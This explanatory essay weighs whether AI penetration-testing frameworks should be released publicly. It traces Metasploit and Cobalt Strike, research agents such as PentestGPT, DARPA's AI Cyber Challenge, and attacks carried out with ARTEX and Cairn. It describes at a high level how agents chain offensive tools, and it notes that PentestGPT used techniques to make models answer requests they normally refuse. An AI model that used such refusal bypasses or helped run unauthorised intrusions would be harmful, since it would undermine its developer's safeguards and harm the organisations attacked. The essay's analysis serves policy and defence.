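# Should AI penetration testing and offensive security tools be publicly released?

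## How the tools work and the older dispute over releasing hacking tools

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. The testers agree with the system's owner on what they may attack, then look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its configuration that an intruder could use. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. Once an exploit works, the tester usually runs another program on the machine, called the payload, which might, for example, accept remote instructions.

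Testers do most of this with offensive security tools, which are software built to carry out steps of an intrusion, for testing or for attack. *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* (Litvak, 2020) sorted these tools into closed products, open-source programs that work as they come, and open-source libraries that a programmer must build into a larger program.

Since 2023, programmers have also been publishing AI pentest frameworks, which let a language model plan an intrusion and operate offensive security tools. Google calls them agentic offensive frameworks. Hadrian's *The AI offensive security boom* (2026) lists 70 open-source AI tools for penetration testing as of March 2026, up from fewer than five before GPT-4 came out in 2023. Hadrian sells security testing, and its broad list includes reverse-engineering aids and models trained on attack data. Security testers were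 arguing over whether to release offensive security tools publicly long before language models could operate them.

### Inside an AI pentest framework

A tester gives the tool a goal, such as finding out whether an ordinary employee's account could lead to control of a whole company network. The language model breaks the goal into steps and picks the first, perhaps listing the machines within reach. A connecting layer turns that choice into a call to a conventional scanner, runs the scanner and collects the output. The framework adds the output to a memory of everything the run has found so far. The model uses this memory to revise the plan and pick the next step. The loop continues until the run reaches the goal, the budget runs out or a person stops it.

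Most of these parts are old. The scanners and exploits are the ones human testers already use, and the connecting layer has also become a standard component. In late 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common format for linking models to outside software. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had adopted it by mid-2025. Hadrian reports that Kali Linux, a free operating system preloaded with testing tools, now includes an official connector.

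The model chooses the tool, words the call, reads the output and decides when to abandon a line of attack. The framework provides access to the tools, memory, and the ability to run many attempts at once. Failures divide in roughly the same way. Some runs fail because a tool is missing or the call to it is malformed, which engineers can fix. Others fail because the system commits early to a dead end, misjudges how hard a task is, or fills its working memory with a hopeless attempt.

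Planning failures are harder to repair, but better models have reduced them. In one benchmark that Hadrian cites, GPT-4-Turbo failed mostly because it lacked direction. It turned an ordinary Linux account into an administrator's in 33% of attempts, and in 83% when a person gave it high-level guidance. On simulated corporate networks, the average number of attack steps completed rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

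A published framework contains connectors, memory handling and a loop, which a competent programmer could recreate. But it also improves whenever a user plugs in a newer model, even if the publisher does nothing more. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts. It gives up that control over an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. An argument for publishing a framework therefore doesn't by itself justify publishing the model behind it.

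### Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

HD Moore began Metasploit in 2003 while working on the penetration testing team of a small security firm. According to *Metasploit and Money* (Moore, 2010), most public exploits were then useless for professional work because their writers had hard-coded details of one particular system and left out what others needed to adapt them. The first release, in October 2003, held 11 exploits. Most people who noticed it thought it was a terrible idea or so badly made that Moore should drop it.

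The design made exploits interchangeable. A user picks a target, an exploit and a payload, then launches the attack. By 2012 the collection had grown to about 900 exploits, and TechTarget's *Metasploit Review* put downloads of the installer at about 65,000 in a typical month. The security company Rapid7 had bought the project in 2009. Moore wrote in Rapid7's announcement, *Metasploit Rising* (2009), that the company would keep it open source. Rapid7 went on to sell commercial editions built on the free core.

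Moore defended publishing exploits on the grounds that criminals already had them and defenders did not. He told GCN (2012) that he wanted to put the two groups "on the same footing", and that almost every exploit in the Metasploit collection had turned up in real attacks first. A Java flaw in August 2012 showed both the risk and the benefit of publishing. Attackers were already using the flaw when Metasploit published an exploit for it, before Oracle had a patch. When the patch arrived, the Metasploit team ran the exploit against it to confirm that the patch worked.

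Pete Lindstrom, an analyst at Spire Security, disagreed. He told TechTarget that Metasploit can reduce a single organisation's risk while raising the overall risk, since attackers can strike before most organisations have time to patch. Nobody on either side had measured whether attackers were in fact faster. David Litchfield, a vulnerability researcher, answered that without such tools "the bad guys would be writing their own tools anyway". But in 2003 the SQL Slammer worm hit 75,000 systems, largely using a demonstration exploit that Litchfield had presented at a conference, and he said that this changed his view of disclosure.

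eWeek's *Open-Source Tool Roots Out More Exploits* noted that early users of Metasploit still needed some knowledge and skill to find vulnerable machines and to know which payload suited which flaw. As Metasploit became easier to use, the security strategist Joshua Corman proposed "HD Moore's Law", which holds that the power of the casual attacker grows at the rate of Metasploit.

Cobalt Strike, which dates from 2012, was instead supplied only to users whose identity and purpose its makers had checked, a practice now called gated access. It is a command-and-control framework that leaves a program called Beacon on a machine the tester has entered, and the tester directs Beacon from a server elsewhere. Criminals got Cobalt Strike anyway by cracking the licence protection and sharing copies. Britain's National Crime Agency says the pirated versions became popular in the mid-2010s and has linked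 them to investigations of the Ryuk, Trickbot and Conti malware and ransomware operations. The training guides and videos that came with the legal product helped criminals as well as paying customers.

In 2021, attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's health service and took over more than 80% of its IT system. Microsoft counted attempts to infect roughly 1.5 million devices with cracked copies over two years, and found state-backed groups from Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran using them.

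In March 2023 a federal court in New York gave Microsoft, Fortra and an information-sharing body for the health sector authority to pursue the servers behind unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike, which Fortra had bought in 2020. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* described the operation as broader and more complex than its earlier actions against single malware families. In one week of June 2024, the National Crime Agency and its partners targeted 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 were offline by the end of that week. Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80% in two years and that the partners had seized more than 200 domains (The Record, *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*).

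The 80% figure comes from Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike. Other trackers show a less dramatic change. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) attributes to Cobalt Strike more than half of the command servers the company linked to offensive security tools in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024. Part of that fall came from the company tracking more tools than before. This count does not refute Fortra's, because it mixes licensed and pirated copies and covers a later period, but it suggests that Cobalt Strike remained very common after the crackdown.

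Criminals who lost access to Cobalt Strike may have switched to other tools. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026) reports that Sliver overtook Cobalt Strike as the most common framework among the botnet command servers it observed. The security firm Bishop Fox released Sliver for free in 2020, and Darktrace's *Sliver C2* (2024) already described it as a popular alternative for attackers. Ransomware intrusions have also involved AdaptixC2, another open framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Utilize AdaptixC2 for Malicious Payload Delivery*. If many criminals did switch, the crackdown hindered them less than Fortra's figure implies. The rankings are consistent with this but don't prove it. Still, gating gave Fortra something to enforce, because an unlicensed copy of Cobalt Strike is illicit whoever runs it, while anyone may run Sliver.

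### The quarrel of 2019

By 2019 Andrew Thompson, who worked for the incident-response company FireEye/Mandiant, had seen enough published tools used in real breaches that he wrote a blog post arguing against releasing offensive security tools on the internet without restriction. Some of his critics made his position sound broader than it was. Miessler's *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control* reproduces a message in which Thompson agreed that offensive testing serves security and that tools help it do so, but objected to sharing them on the public internet.

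Richard Bejtlich, a strategist at the network-monitoring company Corelight, took the same side. When the maintainers of Empire, a published attack framework, predicted that hostile groups would go on using it, he asked why they were updating it. In *Security community tools help intruders*, Bejtlich argues that defenders try to make intrusions expensive, but publishing tools moves the expense of developing them from intruders to researchers. He also argues that publication spreads abilities from a few top groups to ordinary criminals and makes attacks harder to attribute, because anyone could have used a published tool.

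The most common reply was that attackers would build their own tools. Amit Serper, another security researcher, added that this would be worse, because defenders wouldn't know the home-made tools. But daniel-infosec pointed out in *Adding to the Dialogue* that attackers would then have to build tools out of finite budgets, leaving less to spend on other things. The two sides were often talking about different attackers. The added expense may be trivial for a state intelligence service, but it could decide whether a small criminal crew attacks at all.

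Defenders also said that they needed the tools for realistic tests. The best example is Mimikatz, a program that extracts passwords from Windows. *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (scriptjunkie, 2019) credits its publication with pushing Microsoft to add two successive protections, the second of which was Credential Guard. A patch from Microsoft can protect customers who have never heard of Mimikatz, but many other defences require the customer to act. Miessler cites a 2018 Gartner study of 3,160 organisations with a chief information officer, which found that 35% had no cybersecurity staff. He thought that published tools do good where defenders can learn from them, and that control is worth discussing where they cannot. This seems the right test, though the result differs between a bank and a small-town council.

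*Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, a reply to Thompson, warned that restricting access to hacking tools would handicap the weakest and favour insiders deemed "trusted". daniel-infosec agreed that access would be restricted but saw nothing wrong with that, since some drugs also require a prescription. The comparison depends on how well restricted tools can be kept secure. *Misconceptions* pointed to cracked copies of Cobalt Strike and to the secret tools that the US National Security Agency lost to a group called the Shadow Brokers. Bejtlich did not expect to persuade researchers to stop publishing, but he asked them to release advice on detection and mitigation with each new tool.

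Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, observed that hardly anyone in the argument over releasing hacking tools had systematic data. He compiled dozens of open-source attack libraries into the many forms their machine code can take, then searched for those patterns in the malware database of his employer, Intezer, which sells malware analysis. He combined the matches with published reports in a public map of 129 open-source tools. Information Security Buzz (2020) described the search as covering users from low-level malware gangs to state-sponsored groups.

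The map makes it hard to argue that serious attackers avoid public tools, but it cannot show how many attacks would have failed without them, and Thompson's argument depends on that. The map also helps the other side's case, because defenders can search for known code that attackers reuse. Intezer, Litvak's company, told The Daily Swig in *Malware cartographers offer their insights* that it had found many almost undetected samples from Lazarus, a North Korean group, this way. *From Defense to Offense*, by Hilt and Zahravi, describes attackers who use a published project only as a template and rewrite parts of it, which reduces this advantage.

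### What language models may change

Both sides in 2019 assumed that a tool needs a capable operator. eWeek thought Metasploit users still needed the skill to choose a target and match an exploit to it. In an AI pentest framework, the model supplies something close to those skills. Novice uplift is how much more an unskilled attacker can achieve with a tool than without it. In one experiment reported by Hadrian, an undergraduate with no security background entered Austria's national hacking competition with an open-source AI framework and finished within the range of intermediate competitors who had trained for months. The experiment involved only one student, in a contest with set puzzles. Still, the skill requirement was one of the few limits on misuse of a published tool that nobody had to enforce.

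The speed of these tools is relevant to Lindstrom's old complaint about patching. RapidPen, a research framework published in February 2025, took an average of 200 to 400 seconds to get from a network address to control of a machine, and cost 30 to 60 cents a run. A system built on PentestGPT, an early research framework, took over four of the five machines in a test network for $28.50 in model fees. At these prices, an attacker can tolerate a high failure rate because the framework can try every exposed machine at once. Meanwhile, a defender may still need a week to install a patch.

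The third assumption concerns published write-ups. Patrick Fussell leads attack simulation at IBM's X-Force, which sells offensive testing. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, he argues that less experienced attackers used to need time to use a published technique, because they had to read the write-up, build a laboratory and work through the failures. Defenders made use of that delay, which models trained on the same write-ups now shorten. Fussell expects the most advanced work to move to invitation-only groups. He is willing to accept that newcomers will find it harder to learn and that companies that build detections from public research will have to pay for private partnerships.

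Fussell does not measure how much any write-up adds to a model's ability, and grants that anyone can still learn from the older material. Secrecy could therefore protect only new techniques, and only until someone uses one and an investigator describes it. *Misconceptions* argued in 2019 that reports on breaches also teach attackers what works. A model can train on those reports too, even if everyone stops publishing offensive tools.

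## Why researchers and the US government publish, and why one group held back

University researchers built many of the early AI pentest frameworks, and most of them put the code online for anyone to use. They mainly argue that penetration testing is slow and requires scarce, expensive specialists, so a program that did part of the work would let more organisations find their weaknesses before an intruder does.

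### PentestGPT and the habit of releasing code

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PENTESTGPT*, began by testing how well ordinary chatbots could guide break-ins on 13 practice machines. The machines came from HackTheBox and VulnHub, two sites where people train by breaking into deliberately vulnerable computers. The researchers split the known solution for each machine into small steps, 182 in all. Human testers then carried out whatever GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Google's Bard suggested and typed the results back in, without adding expertise of their own. GPT-4 did best, completing 95 steps and gaining control of five machines.

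The models were good at single steps, such as configuring a scanner or reading its output. They failed most often because they lost track of the whole test. A single tool can return pages of output, and once a conversation exceeded the model's text limit, early findings were lost. The models also focused on the most recent findings, so they kept probing one service and neglected a more promising one found earlier.

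PentestGPT splits the job between three modules, each with its own conversation with the model. The reasoning module keeps a written tree of tasks that records what has worked, what has failed and what is left to try. After each result, it updates the tree and picks the most promising task. It also checks that only the lowest-level entries have changed, since a change higher up suggests that the model has hallucinated. The generation module starts a fresh conversation for the chosen task and turns it into detailed steps, then into commands. The parsing module condenses long tool outputs for the other two. On one practice machine, the plain model found a file-transfer service that accepted uploads but did not link it to the website on the same machine. PentestGPT identified that both exposed the same files, and got in. Without the reasoning module, PentestGPT did worse than GPT-4 alone.

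On the benchmark, PentestGPT completed 58.6% more steps than plain GPT-4. Deng and colleagues then tried it on ten current HackTheBox challenge machines. The paper reports four successes in its introduction, for $131.50 in model fees, but five in its results table. Each machine got five attempts and counted as a success if at least one worked. Of the 50 attempts, 17 worked. A person still had to carry out the commands.

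The PentestGPT paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, and its results are already out of date. In *APT-Agent* (May 2026), Li, Abuadbba and colleagues ran their own framework and PentestGPT 70 times each against seven services on a practice machine. APT-Agent stole the target file in 84.29% of its runs and PentestGPT in 18.57%. Both used GPT-4o, which was already an old model by then. The comparison put PentestGPT at a disadvantage because it is designed to work with a human operator, and any run that needed more than three human interventions counted as a failure. The test was also easy for an automated system, because the target, Metasploitable 2, is deliberately built with many vulnerabilities, and where a service required password guessing, the list of guesses included the correct password.

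APT-Agent adds two main parts to the usual loop. One checks exploit names in the model's output against a list of 3,253 existing exploits, and the other keeps a short log of failed commands. With both removed, it still succeeded in 54% of runs, so more than half of its lead over PentestGPT came from something else, probably its full automation and the rule about interventions. Still, Li and colleagues could run the comparison, and report enough for others to criticise it, because PentestGPT's code was public. They published their own code too.

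Deng and colleagues justified their work by the principle that "the best defense is a good offense". Their co-author Mayoral-Vilches (2025) applies this principle to robots in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, a doctoral thesis that the company Alias Robotics helped fund. He argues that manufacturers take little responsibility for security and leave the burden to the factories that use the robots, so somebody has to attack the robots first to protect them. He released much of his work as open source.

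The long-term goal of PentestGPT was to let people without deep security knowledge run penetration tests. That would help a small company with no specialists, but it would also help unskilled attackers break into that company. The safeguards Deng and colleagues describe are ethical guidelines, cooperation with the security community and software that monitors how people use the tool, but anyone with the code can remove the monitoring. PentestGPT also used techniques that get models to answer requests they would normally refuse, which weakens one of the controls a model company has.

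Researchers nevertheless usually released their code. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 15 prototypes and found that ten had published code. Thirteen of the papers discussed ethics, but only three gave concrete advice on detecting such attacks or fixing the weaknesses found. The most common justification was that defenders must prepare for attackers who use the same methods. A fifth of the papers described their prototype as not yet good enough for real use. That is a poor reason to publish a framework, because users can later switch to a better model. Singer and colleagues wrote that their system's small set of exploits limited the harm it could do, even though it fully completed its attack in five of ten simulated networks.

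Happe and Cito, who wrote three of the reviewed papers, favour release. They distinguish a generic tool, which automates one kind of attack, from an exploit for a particular flaw. Testers routinely publish generic tools. When they find a new flaw, they usually tell the software's maker first and wait for a patch. Google's Project Zero, for example, allows 90 days. Happe and Cito consider AI pentest frameworks generic tools. They accept that autonomy increases the possible damage, but would limit it with measures such as human approval of risky actions. Human approval protects a client from a careless tester, but an attacker can leave that step out.

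### The prompts that Kang's group withheld

Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois decided differently in 2024. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) studied 15 flaws that were already public but still unpatched on some systems, and reproduced them in isolated test environments. Their agent was only 91 lines of code. It gave a model a web browser, a search engine, a terminal, a file editor, a way to run programs, and a detailed prompt that encouraged it to be creative and keep trying.

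When the agent also had the public description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 87% of the 15 flaws within five attempts, and 40% of single attempts succeeded. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none. Fang and colleagues put the cost at $8.80 per successful exploit, against an estimated $25 for a human expert. Without the description, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws (7%). It identified the right weakness in a third of cases but could rarely exploit it.

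The group showed OpenAI its findings before publication. OpenAI asked it not to release the prompts, and the group agreed to supply them only on request. It cited a custom in security and machine learning of omitting dangerous details. In an earlier paper on hacking websites, which Happe and Cito quote, the group had written that "the potential downsides of a public release outweigh the benefits".

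In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, the security researcher Rohlf (2024) argued that the group had misread its own result. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws. Most were only a few lines long, and all were linked from the flaws' entries in the official US database. The agent had web search, so it could have looked them up. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw without web search, it failed because the description left out a detail that the published exploits contained. He concluded that the agent was a clever scanner that combined other people's work. Nobody could check whether he was right without the prompts, the code or the model's outputs.

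Rohlf's objection is strong against the claim that GPT-4 could devise exploits, but it matters less to whether AI agents help novices carry out attacks. Someone who cannot use a published exploit alone gains from an agent that finds and runs it. His test does help show how far the danger extends, because an agent that only looks things up is no use against a flaw with no published exploit.

It is also hard to say how much the withholding reduced the risk of misuse. A programmer could rebuild the 91 lines of code from the paper's description. But Fang and colleagues suspected that their prompt was the main reason their agent had beaten a similar one from another team. If so, they withheld the part that was most useful to attackers and that other researchers most needed. Logs of the agent's searches would have largely answered Rohlf, and the group could perhaps have published those without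 the prompt.

Kang's group went on to build teams of agents, in which a supervisor directs specialists in different kinds of attack. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) reports results up to 4.3 times better than those of earlier agents on 14 real flaws. In 2025 the group published a test that others could run, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), which contains 40 critical flaws in open-source web applications, each set up in an isolated environment. An automatic grader checks whether the agent has achieved any of eight outcomes, such as reading a secret database table or logging in as an administrator. The group made a working exploit for every flaw to prove that the task was possible, spending 5 to 24 hours of labour on each. The best agents exploited 13% of the flaws.

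The data and code for CVE-Bench are public, and other researchers have since found faults in how it judged success. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), version 2.0 fixed these problems, and version 2.1 stopped counting a file upload alone as a successful attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on the flawed first version in February 2026. Some of that may reflect lenient grading, but the earlier agents scored 13% with the same grader. A public benchmark lets outsiders test claims about an agent's attack ability without having a copy of the agent, so it addresses much of Rohlf's complaint at a lower risk than releasing the agent.

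### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The US government has paid for public release on a much larger scale. From 2023 to 2025 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a competition to build cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and patch software flaws without human help. In the final, each system received the code of real open-source projects in which the organisers had planted flaws. It had to return an input that triggers a flaw, to prove it exists, and a patch that removes it. It also earned points for judging bug reports correctly. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account, notes that the systems had no internet access beyond approved language models and what they needed to build the software.

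The seven finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Patches took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 real flaws, for which the teams supplied 11 patches, all for Java programs. The teams supplied none for the six real flaws in programs written in C, a language common in operating systems and devices, though the maintainers of one program found and patched its flaw in parallel.

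DARPA gave the average cost as about $152 per task. Its slides, *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, count a proof, a patch, an assessed bug report or a bundle of these as a successful task, so $152 is not the average cost of repairing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and models, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. That overstates the cost of a repair, since seven teams were going over the same code and also found real flaws, but it is closer than $152 to what a repair cost in the competition.

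All seven finalists agreed to publish their systems under open-source licences, and four did so on the day of the results. DARPA reasoned that finding and fixing flaws by hand is slow, expensive and dependent on too few people, while attackers already use AI to work faster. It wanted publication to get the systems into use quickly. "There is no excuse not to leverage this flavor of automation," the programme manager Andrew Carney said at the time, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

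DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and had earned $830,000 of the money, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Trail of Bits, which came second, has been working with the US health department to find flaws in medical devices. The companies that run power, water and other critical infrastructure have been slower to take up the tools. Theori, which came third, sells its system and had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some companies did not understand how the system would work on their equipment and others could not get permission to use it, and making software free did not solve either problem.

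### From patching to breaking in

DARPA and the PentestGPT paper both argue that there is too much software for too few experts. That reasoning applies equally to tools that patch software and tools that break into it, but a patch can benefit more people than a penetration test. When an open-source project accepts a patch, everyone who installs the update gets the fix. A penetration test gives one owner a list of weaknesses to fix, and the next organisation needs its own test.

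An attacker can run a cyber reasoning system that writes patches, keep the proof that a flaw exists and throw the patch away. This could be worse than using a framework that tries only known flaws, because no defender would know what to fix. The attacker would still need to do more work to get from setting off the flaw to controlling a machine. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, had systems both exploit and patch flaws in simplified programs, but the newer competition left exploitation out.

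Leaving it out protects less than it once did. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had, on its own, built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser. A patch shows where the flaw was, so attackers can work from each new one until users install it. Anthropic sells the models, but here it was describing a danger of its own product. Defenders' main advantage with a published cyber reasoning system is timing, because maintainers can run the system before they release a new version, while attackers have to wait until the code is out.

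A published framework gives its users no such head start, because it works on systems already in operation and attackers can choose which ones to target. It does find problems that patching a single program would not fix, such as weak passwords or the two services on PentestGPT's practice machine that were dangerous only in combination. This kind of testing is needed, but DARPA's results are not evidence that publishing a framework meets that need, so the case for publishing frameworks requires separate evidence.

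### What defenders have gained so far

The low cost of automated testing is well documented, but mostly on practice targets. PentestGPT's benchmark contained no secure machines, so it could not measure how often the framework would raise a false alarm and waste a client's time. It is reasonable to guess that cheaper testing improves security, but none of these experiments compared break-ins at organisations that used a published framework with break-ins at similar organisations that did not.

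Some of that gain would come even without published frameworks. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes how Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. He gave the model part of the code and ran the same prompt 100 times, and eight of the runs identified the flaw. Heelan, a skilled researcher using a commercial model, did not need somebody else's framework. Less skilled defenders and attackers need one most.

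The benefits to research have been more visible. Li and colleagues could compare their own system with PentestGPT, and outsiders could find and correct the faults in CVE-Bench, while the 2024 result from Kang's group stayed in dispute. Such gains in knowledge about attacks help defenders only when somebody acts on them.

Detection is the weakest of the claimed benefits for this kind of tool. In the 2019 dispute, supporters of publication could point to malware that defenders had caught because it reused public code. But malware has to run on the victim's machine, whereas an AI pentest framework mostly stays on the operator's computer and sends out ordinary scanners and exploits, so the victim may never see the framework's code. Defenders can still study a published framework to learn how it behaves, but the advice in three of the 15 projects that Happe and Cito reviewed is much weaker evidence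 than a measured detection rate.

The best evidence of benefit comes from flaws found and patched. FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance* reports that the team that came fourth in DARPA's final has since used its system to find 62 flaws in 26 open-source projects. Maintainers have confirmed only 43 of them, and only 36 have patches. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, announced that the Open Source Security Foundation was adopting OSS-CRS, a framework for running the competition systems together. According to a summary of the announcement on daily.dev, OSS-CRS has found 25 flaws in 16 projects, but between 20% and 40% of AI-written patches pass automated checks despite being wrong, so volunteer maintainers have to catch the errors. Users then have to install each update, and power plants and hospitals often run customised equipment on which patches are hard to test and may be impossible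 to install.

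## What attackers have done with released tools

By late 2026 the FBI, Google, Amazon, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had reported intrusions in which attackers used published AI pentest frameworks. Warnings about these frameworks had begun a year earlier, with much less evidence. The four companies sell security products or cloud services, so they can observe attacks closely. What each of them saw matters because they also have a commercial interest in alarming people.

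### Downloads, boasts and a shared address

The alarm over a framework called Villager in 2025 was based on about 11,000 downloads and a comparison with Cobalt Strike, a tool made for testers that criminals adopted. The comparison came from Straiker, which sells security for AI systems, and is in effect a prediction that criminals will adopt Villager too. That may prove right, but the comparison isn't evidence that Villager has been used against anyone. Neither is the download count, which includes testers, researchers and curious people as well as criminals.

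The evidence on HexStrike AI, also from 2025, at least came from self-described attackers. Check Point, a security vendor, reported that users of criminal forums claimed the framework could exploit flaws in Citrix products in under ten minutes. But these users have reasons to boast, especially if they hope to sell access to the machines they say they have entered. They also didn't say how many attempts failed, or whether an ordinary published exploit would have been just as quick.

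In early 2026, the CyberStrikeAI framework was found running at an internet address tied to the compromise of more than 600 Fortinet FortiGate firewalls. The attackers had probably at least tried it. The link does not prove that they used it to break into any of the firewalls, since one server can run many tools. They got in through weak credentials, which simple password-guessing programs could exploit long before language models existed.

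Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* has more direct evidence, from the activity records of Amazon's cloud service. Elastic, which sells software for searching such records, followed one intrusion across eight user identities and four accounts over 16 days. At one point the intruder made 56 requests in 141 milliseconds, too fast for a person to type them or for a language model to consider each one in turn. Most likely, ordinary code carried out a batch that the model or its operator had launched. Zeljka Zorz's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike and Kaspersky have also described attacks by Chinese-linked hackers using CyberStrikeAI and a newer framework, ARTEX.

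### ARTEX

ARTEX appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in August 2026. Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer, developed it (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). A main agent coordinates others that plan and carry out the work and can follow several lines of attack at once. Li said in October that malicious users had abused the tool, but denied responsibility for their crimes. Li later took the code down.

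By then attackers had already used ARTEX to steal data from South Korean financial institutions, according to CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on 7 October. CrowdStrike, which sells monitoring software for company computers, did not identify the attackers.

The largest known ARTEX campaign began ten days later. A Chinese state-backed group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. These organisations included foreign ministries, the offices of a European country's president and prime minister, and 19 US organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear energy.

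Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, puts the number of compromised targets at about 140, based on CrowdStrike's statement that it had confirmed an intrusion or had "moderate confidence" of one at about 70% of the targets. According to KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026), CrowdStrike's report confirmed that the intruders got in and took further action at nine organisations, and it described password guessing and scans for credentials at a dozen or more others. Nine is the safer number for serious intrusions because the estimate of 140 includes less certain cases.

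Microsoft linked ARTEX to a different Chinese state-backed group, Storm-0940, and to an attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. Breaking into such a supplier can give attackers access to its customers. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes Storm-0940's attempts to use ARTEX to reach more software companies this way. It also describes "explosive growth" in successful attacks by AI agents. McCarthy and Ramati work for Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, so their warnings and Google's are not fully independent.

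Criminals found other uses for ARTEX. Amazon reported on 13 November that groups with links to China were using it to steal access keys for AI models. The groups then used the stolen keys to pay for the model use needed to find more keys, which Baba Aissa (2026) calls hacking to survive in *Pirater pour survivre*. In another campaign, attackers used live deepfakes to try to get past the identity checks of cryptocurrency exchanges. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* describes how attackers used AntiFox, an independent copy, or fork, of ARTEX, to steal Amazon cloud credentials.

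These attacks can be very fast. The FBI said in its 13 November alert that some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that human intruders typically issue up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Those figures measure activity rather than progress, because agents also try many things that fail.

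On 5 December the FBI issued a second notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), whose title uses the US government's current term for AI. It reports that attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks have hit several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The agents quickly change requests that fail, use new credentials as soon as they find them, and combine minor configuration mistakes to take full control of a system. The FBI also advises organisations to test their own networks automatically, because occasional penetration tests only measure resistance to attackers working at human speed. This advice is a reason to give such tools to defenders, though not to everyone.

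### Cairn

The most detailed evidence is about Cairn, because some of its users left their control panels open on the internet. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre Fagerland, 2026) explains that Cairn is a general problem-solving program that people can use for hacking. Its agents work in the usual loop and share memory on a board, where a person can add hints at any time.

Fagerland, of the security company NorForge, found more than 20 open panels that he judged likely to be malicious. All of them seemed to be run for money. He saw no obvious state-sponsored activity, but assumed that state-sponsored groups would know how to secure a panel. Some of the other open panels seemed to belong to legitimate testers, who were exposing their clients' weaknesses to anyone who looked.

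A month later Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, reported apparent espionage using Cairn, which it attributed with moderate confidence to Chinese intelligence collection. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Mirko Zorz, 2026) reports that one operator or a small team ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, and gained access or took data at ten. Seven of the targets were in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three in defence or defence policy, and four in human rights and civil society. Operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours.

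Some of the damage was serious. At an industry standards body, the attackers obtained dozens of working passwords and overwrote a document in a live ballot. At a US teachers' union, the framework's log recorded access to more than a million member records. But the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords, exposed cloud services and old published flaws. Unit 42 concluded that the AI had increased the volume and coverage of the attacks but not their complexity.

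Google has also reported that attackers used Cairn in an intrusion in the US aerospace sector, according to *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026).

### The $50 break-in

The busiest group of panels that Fagerland found belonged to a Chinese-speaking operator who was attacking online shops. News reports said this person had tried to break into some 1,200 sites and succeeded at more than 100 companies (about 8%), at a cost of about $50 per success.

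For *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), Reuters did its own review of the activity on the panels and identified the victims, whom Fagerland had not named. The figure of 1,200 sites also comes from Reuters. Fagerland's report counts attack projects rather than sites, and lists more than 1,100 across 14 panels. The rate mixes units because it divides companies by websites. Dividing by Fagerland's project count instead gives about 9%.

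The costs are Fagerland's estimates. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) notes that the panels did not show how much text the models had processed. Model companies charge by that amount, so nobody can check the estimates from the panels. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives a cost of about $5 per project. If about one project in ten succeeds, that comes to about $50 per success, so the $50 figure may have been calculated from the other estimates rather than measured separately. It presumably leaves out the operator's servers and working time.

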